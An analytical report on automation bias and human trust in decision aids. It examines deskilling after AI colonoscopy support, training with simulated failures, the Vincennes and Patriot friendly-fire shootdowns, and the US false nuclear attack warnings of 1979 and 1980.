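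Mackowiak, an economist at the European Central Bank, studied a related problem by modelling people who can process only limited information. In the model, people are unprepared for a situation if it is unlikely, if the right response to it is unrelated to the right response in normal times, and if they benefit from acting as others do. Under some conditions in the model, society would be better off if people thought more carefully about rare events, even though neglecting them can be reasonable for each person.

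Sparse checking also fails when the error rate changes with conditions. Suppose the aid makes one error in 1,000 cases on average, but 20 of every 1,000 cases occur during heavy radio interference, when it is wrong 4% of the time. In the other cases it is wrong about once in 4,900. If a check takes a minute and reveals 80% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes 500 minutes, a check saves 0.4 minutes on average, so a user who knew only the average error rate would never check. During interference, a check saves 16 minutes on average. Checking just those 20 cases would take 20 minutes and save about 320.

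Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for how closely a person's trust follows changes in a system's reliability. When temporal specificity is low, trust reflects only the system's long-term record, so the user is as confident during interference as without it. A display that draws the same clean symbols in both conditions makes this more likely.

An operational picture may also make q very small. An officer who compares a symbol with another screen fed by the same software will almost never find an error, because both screens will show it. Such a check achieves little, however serious the consequences of an error. A useful check needs a source that does not feed the picture, and consulting one may take much longer than a minute.

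### Lost skills and lost awareness

Long reliance on an aid can also make people less able to cope without it. They may lose the skill to do the task themselves, or keep the skill but lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening now. For example, a ship's officer may still know how to fix a position by hand but not realise that the ship is miles off course.

Automation can weaken awareness by removing cues. Lee and See quote a plant operator, interviewed by Shoshana Zuboff, who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire. After the plant was computerised, he felt uncomfortable "being away from these sights and smells."

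Laboratory studies of people who return to manual work have had conflicting results. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three aids with unaided work in one experiment with the life-support simulation. The aids improved performance and reduced workload, but students who had used the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they approved it, had difficulty when they went back to manual control. In a 2002 study by Lorenz and others, described in the same paper, people coped better after using the most automated aid, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret.

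Short periods of automation may do no harm. In a separate experiment with 24 people, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated 10-minute blocks of manual and automated work on flight tasks and found no lasting loss when people resumed control. But an experiment that lasts a few hours cannot show what happens to a skill over months.

The best-known evidence from working professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI software can help by drawing a green box around a suspicious area on the video. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least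 one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the AI may not have caused it. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for procedures with the AI on, also below the original 28.4%. The doctors' own performance may have declined so much that the software could not make up for it, or something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, may have reduced detection in both groups. eWeek mentions that the total number of procedures rose, so the doctors may have been more tired.

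The doctors who led the study told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more in centres that started with higher rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three even if nothing has changed.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. The researchers suggested that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it (Scientific American), but they had not expected the result and so collected no data on its causes (Fortune, 2025). If the AI was responsible, reduced attention is the more likely explanation, because three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma.

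*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills after using AI. The benefit to weigh against any loss is also uncertain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials led people to expect the software to increase detection, but that recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this.

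### Training with failures

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to the loss of skills. For decisions about military force, Heng proposes better education about AI, procedures for challenging assumptions, and institutions with audit trails. These suggestions are reasonable, but Heng doesn't test them. There is more experimental evidence on complacency, which training can reduce by letting people experience the aid's failures.

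In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 23 engineering students and an earlier version of the life-support simulation (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). They told all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it also failed to report two of the ten faults during an hour of training. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it failed to report two faults.

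| | Only told about failures | Experienced missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

Experiencing failure in training worked much better than a warning. Students who had only been warned did almost as well as those who had experienced failure in training, but only after they had been through a real one. In an operations room, that first failure could kill people, which is the argument for letting it happen in a simulator.

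The benefit did not extend to other kinds of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had opened only about 60% of the information they needed to check earlier diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their group in which students who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults that the aid had failed to report.

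Training for an operational picture would therefore have to cover each way the picture can fail. A crew that has practised with missing aircraft may be no better prepared for a wrong identity label, two swapped tracks or an hours-old position. Such exercises take more work to prepare than a lecture and require a simulator that can reproduce the real system's faults. The trained students also made about a third more checks when nothing was wrong, and on a busy shift those extra checks would take attention from other tasks.

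The review by Parasuraman and Manzey concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 11 trained students (18%) still overlooked each unreported fault. The sample was small, and the students were tested on the same day they were trained. Reichenbach and colleagues found that trust began to recover within two hours of an early failure, so a crew would probably need refresher exercises, but these experiments don't show how often.

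### Answering before the advice appears

Another approach is to design the display so that people must form a judgement before they see the aid's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others, so the method may help least for the people most inclined to accept the aid's answer.

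Requiring users to give their own answer first could interrupt the trust loop, because a disagreement gives them a reason to look again at a case they would otherwise not have checked. This is less useful when the aid is very reliable. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the aid is right 99.9% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases, they will disagree about 200 times, and on average the aid will be wrong in fewer than one of these. The person would have to make about 1,000 judgements for a reasonable chance of catching one error, and the other disagreements would teach them to defer to the aid. If the aid were right only 90% of the time, they would disagree in about 260 cases, and the aid would be wrong in about 80 of them. The method is therefore better suited to aids that often fail, or to conditions in which a normally reliable aid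 is known to do badly.

People may also put less effort into a first judgement if they know that software will advise them afterwards. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who would normally recall a patient over a slightly suspicious area might initially decide against it and wait to see whether the software marks the same place. If it doesn't, the patient is not recalled. The radiologist has given an independent first answer, as the procedure requires, but a less cautious one than she would have given without the software. This is a conjecture, which designers could test by comparing first answers from people who expect advice with those from people who do not.

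A crew using an operational picture can identify an aircraft before seeing the software's answer only if it has other evidence. The software would have to hide its identity label while the crew decided, and show evidence such as the aircraft's speed, height and transponder replies. That would take time in an attack, and the crew would still depend on how the software had matched echoes to the track.

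## Did trust in the display cause the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns?

Trust in a display explains a small part of the Vincennes shootdown and a larger part of the Patriot ones. Writers on automation bias often cite both cases, but the crews in both also had very little time and misleading identification signals. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed that the airliner was descending towards them, although their own consoles showed it climbing. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using Patriot, a ground-based missile-defence system, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew.

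### The last seven minutes of Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. Aegis taped the sensor data and the button presses at most consoles, so investigators could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered. The table follows the timeline in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

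| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders require for every aircraft from Iran |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
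| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Rogers begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

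Rogers learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time on a fight with Iranian gunboats that had begun at 06:43. One of the Vincennes's two main guns jammed at 06:50, and the ship turned so hard to bring the other to bear that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the operations room.

The crew also had reasons to expect a fighter. Flight 655 had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft share. Iran had moved F-14s there about a week earlier, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. On each of the previous two days, an F-14 patrol had begun at about 07:00. The airliner should have left at 06:20 but was 27 minutes late, so it appeared at about the time when the crew might have expected a fighter rather than an airliner.

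### How the airliner became an F-14

An IFF query can ask for a reply in several modes, including Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and Mode III, which civilian aircraft use too. Flight 655 answered in Mode III with the code 6760 for the whole flight, but the operator responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply, 1100, which the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s.

The reply probably came from a different aircraft. The operator was using a separate IFF indicator, which accepted replies only from a limited band of distances called the range gate, distinct from the tracker's gate. When he selected the airliner, the range gate settled on Bandar Abbas. It did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Layers in the atmosphere were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft on the ground at the airport could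 have answered. The investigators thought this likely but could not identify the aircraft.

The main Aegis system links each IFF reply to a track, and for this track it recorded only the code 6760. One man matched a code to the wrong aircraft, and another operator then typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen. The mistaken identity therefore came from the crew rather than from data fusion, but anyone who then looked at the screen saw it presented as part of the system's output.

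This step fits automation bias fairly well, because the operator accepted what his indicator showed although other evidence was available. The Mode II code did not appear again, and a colleague who queried the aircraft again received only a Mode III reply. However, Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and could switch Mode II off, so the missing code was only weak evidence against a military aircraft. A genuine Mode II reply would have been strong evidence for one. The operator's serious mistake was to assume that the Mode II reply came from the aircraft he had selected.

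### How the label spread

The F-14 report soon seemed better supported than it was. Several people in the operations room believed that the ship's signals-intelligence team had also reported an F-14, but the team denied doing so. Headquarters agreed that the Vincennes could fire if it warned the aircraft first. But the data link at headquarters was not working, so headquarters could not check the identification, and its agreement added no evidence.

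The label also affected the radio warnings. On the military distress frequency, the ship addressed an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would not have thought the warnings were meant for him. The crew took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. But the force had warned arriving ships in a briefing that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would reply on that frequency, so silence could not help to tell them apart. The ship also sent warnings on the international distress frequency, where silence was somewhat stronger evidence of hostility, but the inquiry thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air-traffic controllers to be listening.

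At about 06:51, one officer saw the aircraft climbing slowly, stood up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was also tracking the aircraft, and its captain, David Carlson, had better reason to doubt that it was a fighter. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), Carlson had his missile radar lock on to the aircraft because a fighter would probably detect the radar and react, but it did not react. It was also climbing steadily and sent out none of the radar signals that an F-14 might. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner, but he did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his own.

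Cox, a Navy historian, was writing 30 years later, and the 1988 record is less definite. The US Department of Defense recorded that Carlson judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, and then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. The Department did not record that he thought the aircraft was civilian, or why he kept silent. Two of his sailors had recognised it as a regular Iranian airline flight. They said they had told the officer in charge of the operations room, who did not remember being told.

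If Cox is right, Carlson trusted the Vincennes's display without being able to see it. He had good reason to trust the ship's radar, since Aegis was the most capable system of its kind. But a longer-range radar would not have helped much with the identification, because both ships already had the aircraft's Mode III code and data showing its steady climb, and Carlson had interpreted them correctly. His trust lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity, because he did not separate trust in the ship's radar from trust in its identification of the aircraft.

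### The descent that never happened

Flight 655 climbed until the missiles hit it, but the petty officer who passed track information to the senior officers repeatedly reported that it was descending. Three others in the room supported him, and the inquiry could not fully explain the discrepancy.

The displays made the mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. An operator had to select a track and read its altitude from a small panel, which gave only the current figure. To know whether an aircraft was climbing, he had to remember an earlier figure and compare the two.

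One explanation is that someone looked up the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the track number 4474, while the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The software correctly merged the two tracks, keeping 4131 and releasing 4474. At 06:51 a British destroyer used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which accurately described an American jet on its way to land on a carrier.

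Cox presents this as fact, but others are more cautious. In *Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems*, Dotterway (1992) used the inquiry's data and an interview with Rogers, and found that the data supported his argument about track numbers and another aircraft. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article, calls swapped numbers one possible explanation. The 1988 inquiry concluded that no such mix-up had occurred, reasoning that no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, but this does not rule out confusion over 4474.

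The tapes give some support to the idea that someone on the Vincennes looked up the airliner's old number, 4474, and read another aircraft's data. Several of the crew remembered a speed of about 445 or 450 knots, although the airliner never flew much faster than 385. The aircraft that had taken over the number was flying at 448 knots, and one operator on the Vincennes selected it for five seconds at 06:52. But that aircraft was then above 11,000 feet, while the crew remembered about 7,800. The system also dropped it 40 seconds later, before the first wrong altitude reached Rogers at about 06:53:45. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior officers selected on their own consoles, so they cannot show whether one of them looked up the old number.

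The inquiry suggested a simpler mistake, in which the petty officer confused range with altitude or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. The reported descent of 1,000 feet per mile fits this well, because listeners would infer that rate if they heard "eleven", "ten" and "nine" as thousands of feet while the aircraft flew from 11 miles away to 9. The petty officer also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. This mistake does not explain the speed of 450 knots, so the crew may have made more than one.

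Some of the memories may also date from after the missiles hit. One controller remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of 6 miles. The airliner passed through that height as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

Navy medical specialists proposed a psychological cause, "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously reject or distort data that don't fit. The petty officer was certain that he was watching an F-14 attack, and the altitude reports became wrong only in the last half-minute before firing. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) cites later reviews that favored another explanation, too much information combined with awkward displays. The two explanations are compatible, because people are more likely to see what they expect when a number is hard to read.

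Whether the false descent counts as automation bias depends on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | What the crew would have done | Role of trust in the display |
|---|---|---|
| Reused track number | Read correct data about another aircraft | They trusted the number to keep meaning the same aircraft |
| Range confused with altitude | Misread or misheard a correct figure | None |
| Scenario fulfillment | Disregarded a correct figure | They trusted the display too little |

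### Trust in colleagues

Whatever the petty officer saw, the officers above him could have caught the error. Rogers relied on an officer beside him for air defence. That officer had a panel directly in front of him showing the correct altitude, but he passed on the reports without looking at it. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", he told investigators. Rogers seldom used his own panel either, because he thought his operators read theirs better. Ding repeats a Newsweek report that another senior officer in the room disliked computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes.

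These officers trusted people they had trained with, and nobody in the room had time to check everything. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Kahn and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the case as a bias against automation, in which the crew failed to accept correct output. That describes the result fairly, but it suggests that the crew considered the display and rejected it, and there is little sign that the senior officers looked at the altitude at all.

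Kahn and colleagues also overstate what Aegis did when they write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". It displayed a rising altitude and a code that both airliners and fighters use, and a person had to work out what these meant. The crew therefore could not have rejected an identification from Aegis, but they did overlook evidence that would have helped them identify the aircraft themselves.

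The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Crowe thought they probably did not, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been an "assumed hostile" that was approaching a ship in battle and not answering. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Rogers's behaviour gives Crist's view some support, because the label alone was not enough to make him fire. At 20 miles he had permission to fire and already believed the aircraft was an F-14, but he waited because his ship had detected no fighter radar. Even without the report of a descent, he might still have fired at 12 miles, because he wanted to act before the aircraft came much closer than 10.

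### Blaming the software's developers

Ding, a political scientist, looks for the cause years earlier, when contractors designed the software. The Navy bought Aegis by a "waterfall" process, in which engineers settle the requirements at the start and sailors try the system only near the end, when it is too late to change much. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar systems in Vietnam, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. The Vincennes had no such indicator. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy reviewed the requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

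Government auditors also found that the tests of Aegis had many limitations. Their report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but they had finished their interviews before it. In the tests, threats came from predictable directions, and crews could often guess when one was about to appear. A crew trained on such tests would have had little practice at telling an airliner from an attacker.

Ding's account of the design flaws is convincing, partly because the inquiry identified similar ones. Crowe proposed an "ascending" or "descending" indicator, and Fogarty wanted the IFF range gate to follow the selected aircraft. Ding adds that the software should have alerted operators when it changed a track number. None of these changes would have guaranteed a different result, since the panel already showed the correct altitude and the officers did not look at it. Crowe's indicator would probably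 have helped most on the large screen, where Rogers could have seen it without having to doubt a colleague.

The claim that the waterfall process caused the flaws is harder to test. Ding's three accidents all involve systems the military bought that way. His example of a better process is flight-planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The software performed well, but it did not have to identify enemies in seconds. A fairer test would compare weapon systems of the same kind developed by each method.

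### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot shootdowns fit the usual idea of automation bias better than the Vincennes shootdown does, because the Patriot crews acted on what the system showed them. Patriot's software classifies the aircraft and missiles that its radar tracks. Depending on the mode, it either waits for an operator to approve an engagement or fires by itself unless an operator stops it.

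On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing both men on board. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, mistaking the battery for an enemy one, destroyed it without causing casualties. About a week later, another battery engaged a false missile track and shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Ding explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile trajectory.

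Ding counts these three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, although in one of them it was the pilot who fired. The two shootdowns alone would be one in six. Neither figure measures the software's error rate, because both leave out the friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked but did not fire at.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, concluded that its operators showed "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Kahn and colleagues, who quote him, describe how the Army encouraged this trust. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics said the training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement, and crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, the software was in a mode that required human approval, and an operator approved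 firing at a wrongly identified track, so human control did not provide an independent check.

Kahn and colleagues add that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War increased this confidence, but that record was weaker than they suggest. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown while the computer ran for a long time without a restart. According to Ding, specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for that long. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been little evidence that the software could tell a friendly jet from a missile.

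### What could a crew check in a minute?

Hawley called the trust both uncritical and unwarranted. Trust is uncritical if people don't look for other evidence, and unwarranted if the system doesn't deserve it. It is easier to establish that trust in Patriot was unwarranted. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers had not corrected the fault and the Army had not included it in training. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found in 2005 that Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in Iraq. The problem had also appeared in exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

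The crews' behaviour is harder to judge. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which Ding quotes, found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. An operator who doubted the classification would normally have checked the IFF reply, but IFF did not work reliably. If nobody had told the crew that the software confused aircraft with missiles, they had no particular reason to doubt it. They may well have been too trusting, but whether this was automation bias depends on what other evidence they could have obtained in that minute. For the crew that shot down the F/A-18, it depends on whether any source could have shown them that there was no missile.

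Holding fire was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the battery. As with aircraft that do not answer an IFF query, the label is more likely to be right where real attackers are common, so trust in the software that is sensible in one war could be deadly in another. A crew in a control van can't easily tell how common attackers are, but its commanders are better placed to know how many such missiles the enemy has and how many friendly aircraft are nearby, and to set the rules for firing accordingly.

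Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares traced the apparent human failures to earlier decisions by designers, testers, trainers and commanders, rather than mainly blaming the operators. The Army had started a "Patriot Vigilance Project" after the shootdowns, originally to study how alert its crews were. The project grew to cover 20 years of Patriot's development, and warned against blaming operators too much. Hawley also told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

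The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over how a battery worked. Ding doubts that this would have helped much in 2003, because even experienced operators would have had little time or information to help them decide whether to overrule the software. He is probably right about a crew that has only one minute and one screen. More control would be useful if operators also had a better source of information, such as a working IFF system or a link to people who knew where friendly aircraft were.

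### What the Navy and the Army changed

Less than seven weeks after the Vincennes shootdown, the US Secretary of Defense approved the inquiry's recommendations, with some changes, and passed them to the Navy for action. Several addressed the errors described above. The Navy was to reconsider whether the large screens should show altitude, and to look for a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected aircraft. Fogarty also proposed missile exercises in which some approaching drones would behave like airliners. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm any important report that arrived just before firing, such as one of a sudden descent. Crist said he would correct the order requiring every track from Iran to be labeled "unknown, assumed enemy".

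Crowe's proposal about confirming reports may be the most useful of these, because it does not depend on knowing why a report is wrong. A glance at the altitude panel would have exposed a reused track number, a misheard range or a mistaken belief about an attack, if the officer selected the right aircraft and took in what he saw. It would have taken only a second or two, unlike many checks on an operational picture. Crist's correction would instead have changed the crew's initial assumption. A crew that begins with "assumed enemy" needs evidence to stop treating an aircraft as hostile, and according to Crowe, the Vincennes crew never received that proof.

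According to Ding, the military updated Patriot's software and adjusted its displays and controls after 2003. He argues that these changes did not affect how the Army buys software. Better identification software would produce fewer false labels, but the experiments on reliable automation suggest that crews who see false labels less often might be less prepared for the ones that remain.

### Army and Navy practice compared

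Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared how the Army uses Patriot and the Navy uses Aegis. The two systems have similar modes. Both can leave identification to people, identify tracks automatically, recommend targets, or fire by themselves while a person keeps the power to stop them. The Army preferred the automatic settings, while the Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft, which they could do by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode. The researchers conclude that the Army's practice favoured the machine and the Navy's favoured people, and that both have led to disaster.

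The comparison shows that buying a system does not determine how people will use it, but it is weaker evidence about which practice is safer. The Army had a reason to automate more, because Patriot crews had to be ready for ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgement than aircraft do. Each service's record also includes only a few disasters, and the comparison omits the times when a crew correctly overruled or followed the system.

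Part of the evidence that the Navy taught its crews to be sceptical is a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. It warns that IFF equipment may not be working properly, and advises crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. If there is no time for that and no correct reply arrives, it tells them to assume the contact is an enemy. Even a crew that had learned to doubt its equipment could therefore start by presuming that an airliner was an attacker if it failed to give the expected reply.

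## How were false nuclear attack warnings recognised as false?

Officers recognised false warnings of nuclear attack mainly by checking data that had not passed through the faulty part of the system. In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, satellites and radars showed no missiles while the main display showed hundreds or thousands. In the Soviet alarm of 1983, the officer on duty had less to check and relied more on his idea of what an attack would look like.

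### Two kinds of sensor

The US warning network checked satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine against ground radars that track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this cross-check a critical feature of the design. Few natural events cause false readings in both kinds of sensor. In 1960 a radar in Greenland reported an attack after picking up echoes from the moon (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012), but a heat sensor would not have registered the moon as a rocket engine.

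The data went to NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed them and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers. These three posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with a display that did not depend on it. Data from the radars that watched for land-based missiles went only to NORAD.

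When something looked like a launch, the posts held a conference call. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine calls in the 18 months to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior officers. Nobody had ever called a "missile attack conference", which would have included the president.

### A test scenario on live screens

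On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display and on screens at SAC and the Pentagon. It included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and a later National Security Archive collection gives the total as 1,400. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the simulation had the features of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

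A memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), describes the response to the false alarm. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the warning was false. But within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct data did not match it, and NORAD began to find inconsistencies at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars showed none of the reported submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

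Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown was closer to the events, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

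A well-known story about that night is less reliable. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote in his memoirs that he heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In this account, an aide woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The account is second-hand, and three calls would be hard to fit into Brown's six minutes.

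Test software had somehow passed its data to the live system, although newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the incident, but its superiors refused for lack of money. Afterwards the military set up a separate test site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

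### The changing numbers of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The chip was in equipment that prepared the messages after the computers had finished their analysis, so NORAD's own screens never showed the false missiles, and its staff could not see what they were sending.

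On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. The error recurred on 3 June and lasted longer. The table draws on Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980); a NORAD briefing paper, *3/6 June False Indications*; and a later reconstruction, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The sources differ on some details, so the times are approximate.

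| Minutes after first false display | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC calls NORAD, which has detected nothing |
| 2 | SAC: display soon clears | SAC sends crews to bombers and tankers to start their engines |
| 4 | SAC: no missiles | Crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | Crews remain on board |
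| 12–15 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that have "already impacted" | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 24–26 | Not recorded | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference, and Pacific Command starts to launch its airborne command post |
| 29 | Not recorded | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32–33 | Not recorded | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

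Air Force staff told the senators' investigators that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They said that no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the posts were receiving different numbers. Brown put most weight on the sensors. He wrote that duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false, because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output and showed no missiles.

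Oddly, the duty officer still escalated the conference ten minutes after it began. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction rejects this explanation as too generous, because NORAD had already said more than once that it saw no attack. People had stopped believing the display, but under their procedures the escalation still triggered the launch of the Pacific command aircraft, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat and stayed in the air for several hours.

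Three days later the error returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and Maryland's showed 2,020. SAC started its engines again and stayed on alert for 17 minutes, although NORAD had rejected the data within about four. According to the reconstruction, this is hard to justify because everyone knew by then that the system was producing false warnings. One possible excuse is that NORAD had installed software to catch the error, so a warning that got past it might have seemed more credible.

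Brown explained that SAC started its bombers' engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because submarine missiles could destroy the bombers within minutes. Starting the engines therefore does not show that SAC believed the display. Crews could easily shut the engines down, and sending the bombers to attack would have required many further decisions by senior leaders.

### Did inconsistent numbers make doubt easier?

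The 1979 display was coherent because it showed a scenario written to resemble a real attack. Checking whether its parts agreed, the strategy Mosier recommends for reliable cockpits, would not have exposed it as false. The same check worked well in 1980, when a report that 220 missiles had already landed was hard to believe because people could see that their own buildings were still standing.

Two of the three reasons Air Force staff gave in 1980 for judging the warning false concern the inconsistent numbers, which is good evidence that the inconsistency helped them. But the documents do not show that it made people doubt the display sooner. In 1979 officers noticed problems within a minute and concluded in under six that the warning was false. In 1980 they reached the same conclusion "within minutes", but closing the incident took more than half an hour, partly because new numbers kept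 appearing. They could also draw on the experience of 1979, so comparing the two cases does not isolate the effect of the inconsistent numbers.

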